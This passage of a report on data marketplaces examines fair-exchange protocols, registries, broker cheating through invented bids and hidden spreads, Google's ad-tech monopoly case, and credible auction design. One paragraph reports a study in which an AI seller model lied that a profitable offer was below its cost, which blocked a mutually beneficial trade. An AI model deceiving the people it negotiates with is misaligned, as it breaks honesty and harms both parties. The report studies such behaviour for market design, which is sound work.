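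This certainty requires a great deal of computing. For a 128-kilobyte file, the seller needed more than 40 seconds to make the proof and the buyer needed about 34 seconds to check it. At that rate, the proof for a 128-megabyte file would take about 11 hours to make and more than nine to check. The encrypted file was also 10 to 50 times as large as the original.

Khabbazian's faster version proves the encryption of only a small random sample. The seller first expands the file with redundant data, so that the buyer can repair errors, and then encrypts everything with a fast, simple method. If the expanded file is twice the size of the original, the buyer can repair errors in up to a quarter of the expanded file. To ruin the file, a seller must therefore corrupt more than a quarter, and 128 random checks would all miss that only about once in ten quadrillion attempts. Because the seller computes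 the sample from the encrypted file, it could in principle keep re-encrypting until the sample missed the errors, so a cautious buyer might ask for about 300 checks. The work of making and checking the proof no longer grows with the size of the file. Khabbazian also moves the payment to the Lightning Network, which handles Bitcoin payments away from the main blockchain. This can cut fees from roughly $10 to less than a cent, and the delay from tens of seconds to about one.

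All these guarantees rest on cryptographic assumptions. For example, anyone who could work out the seller's secret key from its public code could decrypt the file without paying. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it named no algorithms.

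### A mediator who handles only encrypted data

Fair Data Exchange and FairSwap connect a buyer and seller who have already found each other. Banerjee and Ruj add a mediator to match them, but try to keep it from reading the data. At a price of $1,000, with commissions of 3% from the seller and 2% from the buyer, their protocol has seven steps:

1. The seller gives the mediator the encrypted data, the terms of use and an asking price. The contract records their agreement.
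2. The buyer tells the mediator what condition the data must meet and how much it will pay. The contract records this too.
3. The mediator checks the condition and forwards the encrypted data and terms to the buyer. The price is the lower of the two that the parties named.
4. The buyer checks the terms and pays $1,020 into the contract.
5. The seller sends the decryption key directly to the buyer.
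6. The buyer has a fixed time to complain, with evidence.
7. If the complaint is valid, the contract penalises the guilty party. Otherwise it pays $970 to the seller and $50 to the mediator.

The shared record prevents the broker from telling the two sides different prices, as long as both sides read it. The pricing rule needs a correction, though. If the seller asks $1,000 and the buyer offers $800, the rule sets a price of $800 when it should cancel the trade.

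Banerjee and Ruj argue that no single party or colluding pair can profit by cheating. The table lists their reasons and the main weakness in each.

| Who cheats | Why it should fail | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | An honest buyer complains about bad data, and false terms of use stay on record for a court | The buyer can prove only that the data breaks the agreed condition |
| Mediator | The buyer repeats the check before paying, and the record clears the seller if the mediator altered the data | The record must include a fingerprint of the encrypted data; an offer that the mediator never forwards leaves no evidence |
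| Buyer | The seller withholds the key until the buyer pays, and false evidence fails | The buyer can say that the key never arrived |
| Seller and mediator | The honest buyer catches either kind of cheating | The buyer may be unable to repeat the mediator's check |
| Seller and buyer | The contract pays the commission automatically | They can trade privately |
| Mediator and buyer | The seller still withholds the key until the contract has the money | After one payment, the buyer can share the key with the mediator, who already has the encrypted data |

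The missing-key problem is serious because the contract has no record of messages sent directly from seller to buyer. Refunding every buyer who reports a missing key would let buyers take the data and get their money back, while refusing those refunds would let sellers take payment without sending the key. FairSwap avoids this by having the seller give the key to the contract. In this protocol, that would let the mediator read the data, since the mediator holds the encrypted copy. The best solution is probably to combine the protocol with Della Monica and colleagues' method, so that the seller posts the key publicly in a form only the buyer can open.

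A vague condition is harder to fix. In Banerjee and Ruj's example, a medicine shop leaves the record numbers and the type of disease unencrypted and encrypts the rest. The buyer's condition is that the file has at least 10,000 rows and that every disease is diabetes, a heart ailment or a psychological issue. The mediator can easily check this, but a shop could pass the check by inventing 10,000 patients with diabetes. If the buyer then decrypted the file and found nonsense in the other columns, it would have no valid complaint, because the shop had met the condition.

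A careful forger could meet even a stricter condition, such as one that requires plausible doses and a realistic mix of ages. The condition therefore has to require outside evidence, such as an insurer's signed statement that it paid for the prescriptions.

Banerjee and Ruj acknowledge that their design doesn't cover trades outside the system. If a buyer and seller traded without the mediator at $995, each would be $25 better off, but they would give up the contract's protection, which strangers may be unwilling to do. A buyer and seller who have already completed several trades with each other have less to fear, so a mediator is most likely to lose its best customers.

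### What a registry can prove

A registry is a shared log of who offered, owned, sold or bought which data. A blockchain entry can prove that an account posted a file's fingerprint by a certain date, and that a contract transferred a payment. If a broker promises X exclusive use of a file and then sells it to Y through the registry, X can see the second sale. The log also helps a market that pays creators before packagers, because it records who registered a file first.

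The first party to register a file may not have created it. A packager who copies an unregistered file can enter it under its own name, and the log will then support the packager's claim. Changing one record produces a new fingerprint, so a simple registry can't match an altered copy to the original. It also misses private sales and records wash trades, in which allies pretend to buy from each other, as real sales.

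Banerjee and Ruj suggest that a public log of data transfers would have exposed the Cambridge Analytica scandal much sooner, by showing what Facebook's users had agreed to and who had received their data. That seems optimistic, because an outside app developer collected the data and passed it to Cambridge Analytica privately, and a transfer like that would not appear in the log.

A blockchain preserves false data as reliably as true data. If Op4G had registered its fabricated surveys, the fingerprints would still match today even though the answers were invented. A registry can at least prevent a seller from denying what it delivered. If Charlie Javice had registered Frank's customer list, the entry would have shown exactly which list JPMorgan received. Registries should hold fingerprints rather than personal records, because a blockchain entry is hard to delete if a patient objects.

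Having somebody vouch for the data is one way to connect the log to the real world. *Fair and Decentralized Exchange of Digital Goods* describes a marketplace that relies on a third party, called a notary, to confirm that data is authentic. An insurer could do this for prescriptions. The buyer then has to trust the notary, whom a dishonest seller could bribe.

### Paying reviewers to keep bad data out

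A curated registry admits only data that reviewers have approved. *A Decentralized Review System for Data Marketplaces*, by Avyukt, Ramachandran and Krishnamachari, describes a design in which a seller pays a fee and posts a deposit, or stake. The system picks reviewers at random and hides the seller's and reviewers' identities from each other. If most reviewers reject the data, the seller forfeits the stake. Reviewers who voted with the majority receive a reward.

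As with other payments for agreement, reviewers could earn this reward by all voting yes without looking, so Avyukt and colleagues mix in test products with known answers. If a share t of products are tests, and a correct answer on a test earns W, a reviewer who guesses gets half of them right. One who does the work and is always correct gains an extra tW/2 on average. This exceeds the cost of the effort, c, when

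W > 2c/t.

If a review takes $5 of effort and one product in ten is a test, the test reward must exceed $100. Real reviewers make mistakes, which raises the figure. Someone who is right 70% of the time does only 20 percentage points better than a guesser, so the reward must exceed $250.

Seven such reviewers, judging independently, reach the right majority decision about 87% of the time. Paying them would cost roughly $140 for each real product. If the registry charges a fee of $150 and a pharmacy tries to sell a worthless file for $2,400, the pharmacy has a 13% chance of success. That chance is worth about $300 on average, so a stake of $175 is enough to make the attempt unprofitable. An honest pharmacy pays the same fee, and reviewers wrongly reject its file one time in eight. On average, review costs it about $475, mostly in lost sales.

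Independence is a strong assumption here, because a forgery that fools one reviewer will probably fool the others. Avyukt and colleagues list further open problems, including how to generate tests that reviewers can't recognise on a public blockchain. A seller of continuous data could also supply good records for the review and poor ones afterwards, so the registry would have to keep checking.

### The people who order transactions

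Replacing the mediator with a contract gives power to the people who decide which transactions enter the blockchain and in what order, called validators on Ethereum and miners on Bitcoin. They can often see waiting transactions, and they can delay some and insert their own. They therefore have both of the mediator's advantages, seeing what each side is doing and controlling the messages.

Della Monica and colleagues summarise the basic contingent payment as a contract that pays anybody who supplies the right key. Such a contract allows the simplest theft, because a validator could see the pharmacies' key in the queue, copy it into its own transaction and collect the $8,000. Khabbazian's Bitcoin version prevents this by requiring the seller's signature along with the key.

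A party can cheat by paying a bribe to delay the other side's transaction past a deadline. When the pharmacies submit their key, X may be able to read it in the queue and decrypt the file before the contract pays them. If X can also use a bribe to keep their transaction off the blockchain until the deadline passes, it gets its money back, so any bribe below $8,000 leaves it better off. Under FairSwap, a dishonest seller could similarly pay to have the buyer's complaint delayed.

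Longer deadlines make this bribery harder, because a single validator who refuses the bribe can include the transaction. Suppose validators who accept bribes produce 90% of blocks. They could keep a transaction out of ten blocks in a row 35% of the time, but out of 100 blocks in a row (about 20 minutes on Ethereum) only about once in 38,000 attempts. If a few firms produce nearly all the blocks, even 100 blocks may not be enough. *DEXO* (Li, Alom and colleagues, 2025) mentions two newer kinds of contract, MAD-HTLC and He-HTLC, that address this kind of bribery.

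Validators can interfere with auctions and registries too. A validator who sees Y's bid of $8,000 in the queue can tell X. Even if the bid is sealed, the validator can leave it out until the auction closes. A validator could also copy a waiting registration and enter the fingerprint first under another name. The owner can avoid this by registering a hash of the file combined with the owner's account name, because that hash is useless to anyone else.

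### Who must still be trusted in DEXO and PriME-Deal

DEXO is a market where apps sell data collected from their users' phones and sensors. Protected hardware on each user's device runs an approved program that formats the data and splits it into shares, one for each of a fixed group of computers called nodes. A buyer who gets enough shares can rebuild the data, while anyone with fewer learns nothing. The nodes send the buyer encrypted shares, the buyer pays the contract, and the nodes then release their keys.

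Li and colleagues prove that this protects both sides if fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt. But buyers and users must also trust the hardware makers, and users must trust the app's server. The server forwards all the shares to the nodes, so it could rebuild the data unless the devices encrypt each share for the node that receives it. The proof of origin also has a gap, because the approved program runs in protected hardware but takes its raw readings from the ordinary part of the device. A user could feed it invented temperatures and still get a valid signature.

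In a test with 20 nodes, the buyer's query and payment each took about 12.5 seconds to confirm and the key release took about 18, so a purchase took less than a minute. At May 2024 prices, setting up the contract cost $89. Fees were $2.87 for each payment to a node and $3.24 for each key release, so buying shares from 11 nodes would cost about $67 in fees, though combining payments would reduce this. Sharing the revenue costs another 22 cents per user, which is more than many sensor readings are worth. These figures cover only honest trades, because Li and colleagues did not build the dispute process.

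*PriME-Deal* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses how buyers and sellers can find each other without revealing whom they are willing to deal with. A seller might require any three qualifications from a list, such as a research licence or a hospital address. A buyer with enough qualifications can recover half of the decryption key and prove this to the contract without showing which qualifications it used. The buyer then pays, and the seller reveals the other half or loses a deposit larger than the price.

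A central authority issues all the qualifications, and the design assumes that it is honest and never colludes. A corrupt authority could certify anyone as a hospital, so people would have a strong incentive to bribe it. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that open markets split the authority's powers among several authorities.

The dispute process also looks unfinished. If a block of the file won't decrypt, the contract audits a random sample of blocks. If the seller has ruined one block out of 1,000 and the contract checks 50, the audit has a 5% chance of including the bad block, and otherwise the seller gets paid. Under FairSwap, the buyer could identify the error directly. The rules also treat any failed check as proof that the seller cheated, even though the buyer supplies the evidence. Unless the contract rejects faulty complaints, a buyer could submit invalid evidence and get the file,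 a refund and the seller's deposit.

With 200 qualifications on the seller's list, the seller needed about 3.5 seconds to publish an offer and the buyer about nine seconds to prepare a purchase. The blockchain fee is the bigger obstacle. Each purchase used 28.6 million gas, which would have cost about $1,100 at the prices Li and colleagues used for DEXO. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that this fits within a block limit of 30 million gas, but an Ethereum upgrade in December 2025 capped each transaction at about 16.8 million. A purchase would therefore have to use much less gas or move to another blockchain, where users would have to trust different operators.

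## How a mediator profits from seeing both sides

Buyers and sellers have a good reason to tell a mediator things they would never tell each other. If the pharmacies knew that drug maker X would pay $10,000 for their file, they would have no reason to accept $8,000. If X knew that they would settle for $3,000, it would offer little more. But when both sides hide their limits, they can miss a deal that would suit both. A mediator that hears both limits in confidence can find that deal, and can also use what it has heard to take most of the profit.

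### What a well-informed mediator can add

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by having AI models trade with each other. In one negotiation, the seller's cost was 22.4 and the buyer would have paid up to 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller worked out that it would profit at that price, but replied that 25 was below its cost, and later turned down 26 as well. The talks ended without a deal, though any price between 22.4 and 26.6 would have left both sides better off.

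Telling the other side your true limit can be just as costly. When two copies of Grok 4.7 knew each other's exact limits and the seller made the first offer, the seller took 98.7% of the joint gain, even though they had six messages to haggle.

The researchers tested mediation in 30 markets where two traders could swap two kinds of goods. In one market, trader P has three apples and one orange, and trader Q has one apple and three oranges. P values an apple at 5 and an orange at 95, while Q values an apple at 55 and an orange at 45. If they swap three apples for three oranges, P gains 270 and Q gains 30, for the highest possible total of 300. But if Q gives only one orange for the three apples, its gain rises to 120, while P's falls to 80 and the total falls to 200.

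Four models played these markets in two ways. In direct negotiation, two copies of the same model exchanged up to eight messages, each trying to maximise its own gain. In the mediated version, a third copy, told to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade, which the other two privately accepted or rejected.

A mediator that knew everyone's exact values came close to the maximum total gain. When it knew little, or knew only which goods each trader preferred, it did worse than direct negotiation, because traders who talk can learn what the other side wants. All four models achieved a smaller total when the traders themselves knew each other's exact values than when they knew only a ranking of each other's preferences. With GPT-6 Sol in the main experiment, which included the same markets, the total fell because exact values raised Q's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total but reduced P's by 22.5%.

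The two versions also differed in the format of the talks and in what the proposer was trying to achieve, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the mediator's information. More importantly for a market designer, this mediator had no stake in the trade. A broker on commission does, and nobody can simply instruct it to maximise the total gain.

### An invented bid

Suppose pharmacy A offers one drug maker exclusive use of its records for one small town. Drug maker X bids $100 and drug maker Y bids $60, so under the second-price rule X should win and pay $60. At a 10% commission, the broker earns $6 and A receives $54.

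A broker who has seen both bids can submit a third bid of $99 from a fake customer. X still wins but now pays $99, so the broker's commission rises to $9.90. A also earns more, so it has no reason to question the price. If the broker tells A that the price was $60, it also keeps the other $39.

| What the broker does | X pays | A receives | Broker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the auction honestly | $60 | $54 | $6 |
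| Invents a bid of $99 | $99 | $89.10 | $9.90 |
| Invents the bid and tells A the price was $60 | $99 | $54 | $45 |

X can't see the other bids, and a rival could have bid $99, so the bill looks right. A receives what an honest auction would have paid it. Y bid $60 and lost, as it would have anyway.

A and X could discover the hidden $39 by comparing paperwork. But if the broker had only invented a bid, both sets of documents would show a price of $99. To detect the invented bid, X would have to ask every other bidder what it had offered, and the broker could still say that the $99 came from a customer who wished to remain anonymous.

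This works so well because the broker knows X's bid. Suppose it knew only that X's bid was between $60 and $100, with every amount equally likely. An invented bid of $80 would lose the sale half the time, and any invented bid above $60 would reduce the broker's average commission. A broker that also hides the true price from A would do best to invent a bid of $77, which would earn it about $13 on average, compared with about $26 if it could see X's bid.

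### When invented bids are worth the most

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) calculated how much an operator could gain in simulated markets for computing services, where many customers share limited capacity. Inventing bidders brought in 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created, while secretly raising a real customer's bid brought in less than 0.02%. In both cases the same customers received the services as before, so the operator's gain came entirely from overcharging them.

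In the pharmacy example, the overcharge is 39% of what the data is worth to X. An invented bid can raise the price by at most the gap between the two highest bids. If buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, this gap averages $33 with two bidders, $9 with ten and $2 with fifty. A specialised dataset that interests only two drug makers is therefore a much better target than one with dozens of buyers.

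Buyers may eventually notice that they always pay nearly as much as they bid. They should then stop bidding their true values, because the broker is in effect running an auction in which the winner pays its own bid. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, each would do best to bid half its value, and the average price would be $33, the same as in an honest second-price auction. Cheating therefore raises the broker's revenue only while buyers believe the broker follows the rules. This gives the broker a reason to invent bids only occasionally and to leave the winner a believable profit.

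### Four promises a mediator can break

Lovén and colleagues set out four things that an auction's operator must do before bidders can safely bid what the goods are worth to them:

1. Collect every bid without altering it.
2. Award the goods as the rules require.
3. Charge exactly the price that the rules set.
4. Keep bids from affiliated buyers.

They treat the invented bid as a breach of the promise about prices. The other promises are just as easy to break, because each bidder sees only its own bid and result.

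The broker could alter a bid by recording X's $100 as $50. Y then wins and pays $50, when X should have won and paid $60, and A's income falls from $54 to $45. X learns only that it lost, and assumes that somebody bid more than $100. The broker might do this because Y is a regular customer or pays the broker on the side.

The broker could also steer the trade to an affiliate. Suppose it owns a small analytics company that offers $40 for A's records. The broker tells A that neither drug maker met the licence terms and awards the data to its own company. A receives $36, and the broker's company can now use the records to make reports for both X and Y. A platform can steer buyers too. If it owns a pharmacy chain, it can list the chain's files first whenever somebody searches for prescription data.

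A broker can leave every bid unchanged and still break the rules of the award by lying about how many copies are for sale. Suppose three firms would pay $100, $90 and $20 for a copy of a file, A allows the broker to sell two copies, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. The two copies then sell for $20 each. If the broker claims that A will allow only one copy, the price rises to $90 and the revenue more than doubles. Lovén and colleagues describe the same tactic in computing services, where a supplier understates its capacity. That capacity is physical and could be measured, whereas data buyers have only the broker's word for how many licences exist.

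Leaking bids is most useful when the winner pays its own bid. Without knowing Y's offer, X might bid $80 to be safe. If the broker tells it that Y has offered $60, X can bid $61, and A loses $17.10 after commission. Information that reaches only one side also changed the results in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments. They ran auctions with several buyers and sellers and gave some of the AI traders everyone's exact values. For all four models tested, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers had this information and rose when only the sellers had it. (A mediator who carries information between competitors can also help them fix prices, which the section on collusion covers.)

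Two other abuses break none of the four promises. In the first, the broker trades on its own account. Suppose X asks the broker to find records of everybody who takes a new psoriasis drug. Before passing on the request, the broker pays pharmacies A and B $500 each for exclusive rights to those records. It then sells them to X for $4,000. The pharmacies agreed to the price without knowing that a buyer was already waiting.

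The other is copying a seller's product. Suppose A sells a weekly index of flu prescriptions through a platform for $500 a month. The platform can see that 40 firms subscribe, that most of them renew, and which searches led them to the index. It can then build its own index from other pharmacies' records and offer it to the same 40 firms for $300. The platform learns from A's sales that firms want such an index, without taking the risk A took to find out. If the platform also stores A's records, it may not need the other pharmacies' records.

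The four promises don't cover these abuses because they concern how the operator conducts a single auction. A data market needs a fifth promise, that the mediator will use what it learns only to run the market. This promise is harder to check than the others, because a cheated bidder can at least point to a missing bid or a wrong price, while a broker that launches a flu index can always say it thought of the idea itself. The next section covers ways to hold an operator to its promises in advance, or to hide the bids from it.

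### A certifier who reveals almost nothing

A mediator that knows how good the data is can also profit by withholding some of that knowledge. Buyers who can't judge a dataset may want an expert to inspect and certify it. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors can earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the profit from the trade.

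Suppose a file is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to a buyer. Sellers know what their own files are worth but can't prove it, and buyers assume that a file without a certificate is worthless. The certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays the fee, and the certificate contains no information about the file's quality.

If every seller buys a certificate, a certified file is worth $5,000 on average, so buyers will pay $5,000 for it. A seller without a certificate gets nothing, so every seller, including the one with the $10,000 file, will pay a fee of up to $5,000. The certifier can charge $4,999 and leave each seller with $1. Buyers pay a fair price on average but learn nothing about which files are good.

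An honest certifier that revealed each file's exact value would earn less than one that revealed nothing, which could charge every seller the average value. If the honest certifier charged $5,000, only the better half of the sellers would pay, because sellers of poor files would see that the certificate wasn't worth the fee. It would collect $2,500 per seller on average, and any other fee would bring in less.

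The minimal standard matters when some files are so full of errors that a buyer would lose money by using them. The certifier does better to reject these files, because including them would lower the price of all the others. Revealing more detail than this only reduces the certifier's income.

The result depends on several assumptions. In Quesada and Peyrache's summary of the model, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, the seller has no other way to signal quality, and the certifier can discover the true quality and commit to a rule about what it will disclose. A seller who can post a deposit or let buyers audit a random sample has another way to show that its data is good, so the certifier can't charge it as much. The simple case also assumes that buyers care only about the average. Buyers who dislike risk would pay less than $5,000 for a file that might be worthless,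 and more for an informative certificate.

Quality must also be fixed in advance. If a pharmacy can decide how carefully to record its prescriptions, a certificate that every file receives gives it no reason to take care. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose their quality and found that a certifier leads them to improve it, but by less than if buyers could see it themselves. Under those conditions the certifier can choose anything from full disclosure to vague or partial reports. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that silence has one advantage, because no seller will bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing.

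Competition can make it unprofitable for a certifier to withhold information. Suppose a second certifier offers to reveal each file's exact value for $1,000. The seller of the $10,000 file would keep $9,000 by switching, compared with $1 by staying. Once the sellers with the most valuable files leave, the files that still carry the vague certificate are worth less on average, so the sellers with the next most valuable files leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure, though this is not certain. A data market with only one approved inspector, or one whose operator does all the scoring, has no such competition.

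Certificates that give little information are common. *Coarse Grades*, a study of why certifiers use broad categories, notes that organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, give a pass or fail and typically keep the exact results confidential. A simple label may be easier for buyers to use, so it doesn't by itself show that a certifier is exploiting anyone. A buyer of data should still ask whether the inspector knows more than the certificate shows, and who would have to pay to find out.

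### How Google used its position between websites and advertisers

The best-documented case of a mediator that could see both sides comes from online advertising. Websites, called publishers, sell the space around their articles one view at a time, through the kind of auction that Mobilewalla bid in. Advertisers base their bids on data about the viewer. A shoe shop might bid $10 per thousand views to reach people who have recently searched for running shoes, and $1 to reach everyone else.

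Google ran the main tools at each step. Publishers used its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), to decide which advert filled each space. Advertisers used its buying tool, AdWords, now called Google Ads. Google's advertising exchange, AdX, ran the auctions between them. Google therefore served both sellers and buyers while its own exchange competed with others for the same sales.

Three of Google's policies affected who could see or use which prices. The examples below give prices per thousand views and leave out fees.

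First Look let AdX buy before its rivals could bid. DFP gave other exchanges a fixed ranking based on their average past prices, but let AdX bid live for each view. If AdX beat the highest average, it won. Suppose a rival exchange had paid $2 on average, but one of its advertisers would have paid $5 for this viewer. AdX could win with a bid of $2.10, and the publisher would never learn about the $5.

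Publishers responded with header bidding, code that collects live bids from several exchanges before the page calls DFP, Google's ad server. But DFP then passed the winning bid to AdX as the price to beat, an advantage known as Last Look. Suppose the best rival bid was $3 and an AdX advertiser was willing to pay up to $4. In a sealed auction where winners pay their own bids, that advertiser might have offered $3.50 to be safe. With Last Look, it could win for just over $3, and the rival had no chance to respond.

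Last Look also left rivals with the worst views. Suppose AdX's advertisers knew that a certain viewer never bought anything. They would decline to beat the rival's $3 bid, and the rival would win a view worth much less. A bidder that always moves before a better-informed one tends to win when it has bid too much.

Google gave up Last Look in 2019, when AdX changed to an auction in which winners pay their own bids. At about the same time, it introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange and buying tools than for their competitors. A publisher that expected Google's advertisers to value its readers more highly might have wanted a minimum of $5 for them and $3 for everyone else. Under the new rules, it had to choose one minimum for all of them. This took away one of the few ways a publisher could defend itself against a better-informed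 buyer, although it gave Google no new information.

### Project Bernanke and the hidden spread

Another programme, Project Bernanke, closely resembled the hidden spread in the pharmacy example. It concerned how AdWords bid for its many advertisers. *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (2012), an analysis of the exchange's rules, had already explained how a firm in that position could profit. At the time, the exchange used second-price auctions and let each such firm submit its two highest bids, so that the lower one could set the price.

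Suppose the firm's two best advertisers bid $10 and $6, and the best bid from anyone else is $4. If the firm submits both bids, the $10 bidder wins and the price is $6. If the firm hides the $6 bid, the exchange charges the firm only $4. The firm can still charge its advertiser $6, telling it this was the second-highest bid, and keep the $2 difference. The advertiser pays what it expected, and the publisher cannot know that a $6 bid existed.

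According to a lawsuit by Texas and other states, Google began doing something similar in 2013 and used the money to win other auctions. Suppose AdWords' best bid for another view was $5, and a rival buying tool bid $5.50. AdWords could raise its own bid to $5.60, win at a price of $5.50 and cover the other 50 cents with the money it had saved. The first publisher would lose $2. The second would gain 50 cents, because an honest auction would have sold its view to the rival for $5. The rival would lose an auction it should have won.

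Google acknowledged the Bernanke programme in its reply to the lawsuit but denied that it was improper. It compared the bidding data behind the programme with the data that other buying tools hold. That comparison leaves out the fact that Google, unlike the owner of an independent buying tool, also runs the exchange and the publisher's ad server.

### What the court found and what remains alleged

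On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and advertising exchanges. As Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, recounts, she found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX, and that it had used policies including First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules to put competitors at a disadvantage. These are findings of a court after a trial. (Google later offered to drop Unified Pricing Rules and not to rebuild the other two, and in September 2026 the judge ordered changes to its conduct without breaking it up, as the section on legal duties explains.)

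The claims about Project Bernanke remain allegations by the states, because the judgment against Google rested on the tie and on policies like those above. The court also did not find that Google invented bids. AdX's rules gave Google's side an advantage, and publishers could see some of those rules, whereas the broker in the pharmacy example breaks its own rules and hides it.

How much Google will have to pay publishers is also unsettled. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that another judge, P. Kevin Castel, will allow jury trials on how Google's conduct with AdX harmed major publishers. The publishers are claiming $3.2 billion, but a jury could award much less or nothing.

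In a statement quoted in AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025), Google said it had won part of the case because the court found that its advertiser tools and its acquisitions, such as DoubleClick, did not harm competition. It disagreed with the decision on its publisher tools, saying that publishers have many options and choose Google because its tools are "simple, affordable and effective".

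This defence has some merit. A publisher with few staff may gain more from one system that works than it loses to a slightly lower price, and First Look did at least pay more than a rival's average. But the tie weakens the argument that publishers chose freely. A publisher that wanted live bids from AdX also needed Google's ad server, so its use of DFP is weak evidence that it preferred DFP to other ad servers. The publisher in the First Look example also couldn't weigh the cost of the arrangement, because it never saw the $5 it missed.

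### Where a market for datasets differs

An advertising exchange sells a person's attention, and data about that person only affects the price. A publisher also has only a fraction of a second to sell that attention before the page loads, so it can't hold out for a better offer or try another exchange the next day. But Pharmacy A can wait a month, ask a second broker for a quote, or call X. A data broker therefore has a weaker hold over its sellers than Google does, at least where sellers know who the buyers are.

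In other ways the data broker has more opportunities to cheat. An exchange can't sell the same view twice, but a broker that holds A's file can sell it again next year, secretly license it to Y, or turn it into a product of its own. A broker can also tailor its lies to each customer, and if it invents one bid for one buyer, the only evidence may be an invoice. Google's policies, by contrast, applied to millions of publishers at once, which left a court with documents and complaints to examine and engineers to question.

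Cheating is also easier to detect when there are many sales. An exchange runs so many auctions that anybody with its records can look for patterns, such as prices that land just below the winner's bid too often or bidders that regularly push up the price but never win. Pharmacy A, by contrast, might sell three files a year through its broker. If X pays close to its bid in two of those sales, that could easily be chance, and A and X would need many years of sales, or the other bidders' records, to tell whether the broker had cheated.

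## Limiting what a mediator can see and change

A data market can defend itself against its mediator by choosing rules that the mediator cannot profitably break without someone being able to notice, or by keeping the bids and the data secret from the mediator. Better rules are easier to adopt, but they mostly protect prices. Secrecy protects more, but it requires cryptography or special hardware, and participants have to trust whoever runs it.

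### What makes an auction credible

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, imagine an auctioneer who telephones each bidder separately. A bidder knows what was said on its own calls, whether it won and what it paid, but nothing about the other calls. The auctioneer can therefore break the rules undetected as long as each bidder's experience could also have arisen under the rules, given some set of bids from the others. Akbarpour and Li call this a safe deviation. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

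The invented bid of $99 in the previous section was a safe deviation, because a real rival could have bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted doing much the same to an elderly customer who mailed in high bids. The customer should have paid the second-highest bid, but the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot.

An auction's designer might want it to be sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible. A sealed-bid auction is quick because each buyer bids once, without learning anything about the others. A strategy-proof auction makes bidding one's true value the best plan whatever the others do. Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises the seller's average revenue can have any two of these properties but not all three.

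| Auction | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |

Each auction in the table, with the right minimum price, is essentially the only one with its pair of properties. The theorem covers single-item sales in which only the winner pays. It assumes that buyers' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must meet a technical condition called regularity.

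### Why two of the auctions pass

Suppose drug makers X and Y could each value the pharmacies' file at anything from $0 to $10,000, with every amount equally likely. As before, their actual values are $10,000 and $8,000.

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. With no minimum price, each drug maker does best to bid half its value, so X bids $5,000 and Y bids $4,000. The broker can't charge X more than $5,000, because X knows what it bid, and selling to Y would bring in less. But X has to guess how far below its value to bid, and if it guesses badly, it may lose the file to a company that values the file less.

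In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. X's best plan is to stay in until the price reaches its value. When Y drops out at $8,000, the broker knows only that X's value is between $8,000 and $10,000. Selling now would earn $8,000. If the broker instead pretends that Y is still bidding and raises the price to $9,000, X will drop out half the time, so average revenue would fall to $4,500.

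Without a minimum price, if Y had dropped out at $3,000, the broker could have used a fake rival to push the price to $5,000. X would have stayed in five times out of seven, for average revenue of about $3,570. Starting the auction at $5,000 removes the incentive to fake bids, because above that price each fake increase loses more in missed sales than it gains.

A sealed second-price auction fails because the broker already knows every bid when it sets the price. Honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy only if their payment depends on other people's bids, which they can't see.

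Ascending auctions are slow. Raising the price from $5,000 to $8,000 in steps of $100 takes 30 rounds. An advertising exchange that has to finish in milliseconds can't run that many, but a broker selling one file to two drug makers can easily run them by telephone in an afternoon.

### Two gaps when the goods are data

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer cannot sell the item to several bidders by making counterfeit copies. That is reasonable for a painting, but a broker can copy a data file for nothing. In the first-price example, the broker could tell X and Y each that they had won exclusive use and collect $9,000. Each would see exactly what the winner of an honest auction sees. For an exclusive data licence, even a first-price auction is credible only if buyers can discover a second sale, for example through a registry or a watermark.

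The results also assume that the auctioneer is the seller. When the two are separate, the auctioneer can cheat the seller too, by hiding the true price, as in the earlier examples. A credible auction then needs a payment record that both sides can read, like the one kept by the smart contracts described earlier.

### Sealed bids with a deposit

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma by adding a second round and some cryptography. When all the buyers' values come from the same distribution, their auction works as follows:

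1. Each buyer puts its bid in a commitment, the cryptographic sealed envelope described earlier, and sends it to the auctioneer.
2. The auctioneer forwards every commitment to all the buyers.
3. Each buyer reveals its bid to the auctioneer.
4. The auctioneer forwards the revealed bids to all the buyers, who check them against the commitments.
5. The highest revealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest revealed bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher.
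6. Anybody who sent a commitment but did not reveal the bid pays a fine to the winner. In practice, the market would collect a deposit in advance.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but it has to commit to any fake bid it shows a buyer before that buyer reveals its own. The commitments must also be impossible to alter. With some commitment schemes, a broker holding X's sealed bid could turn it into a sealed bid for one dollar less without reading it, and open the altered bid once X had opened the original.

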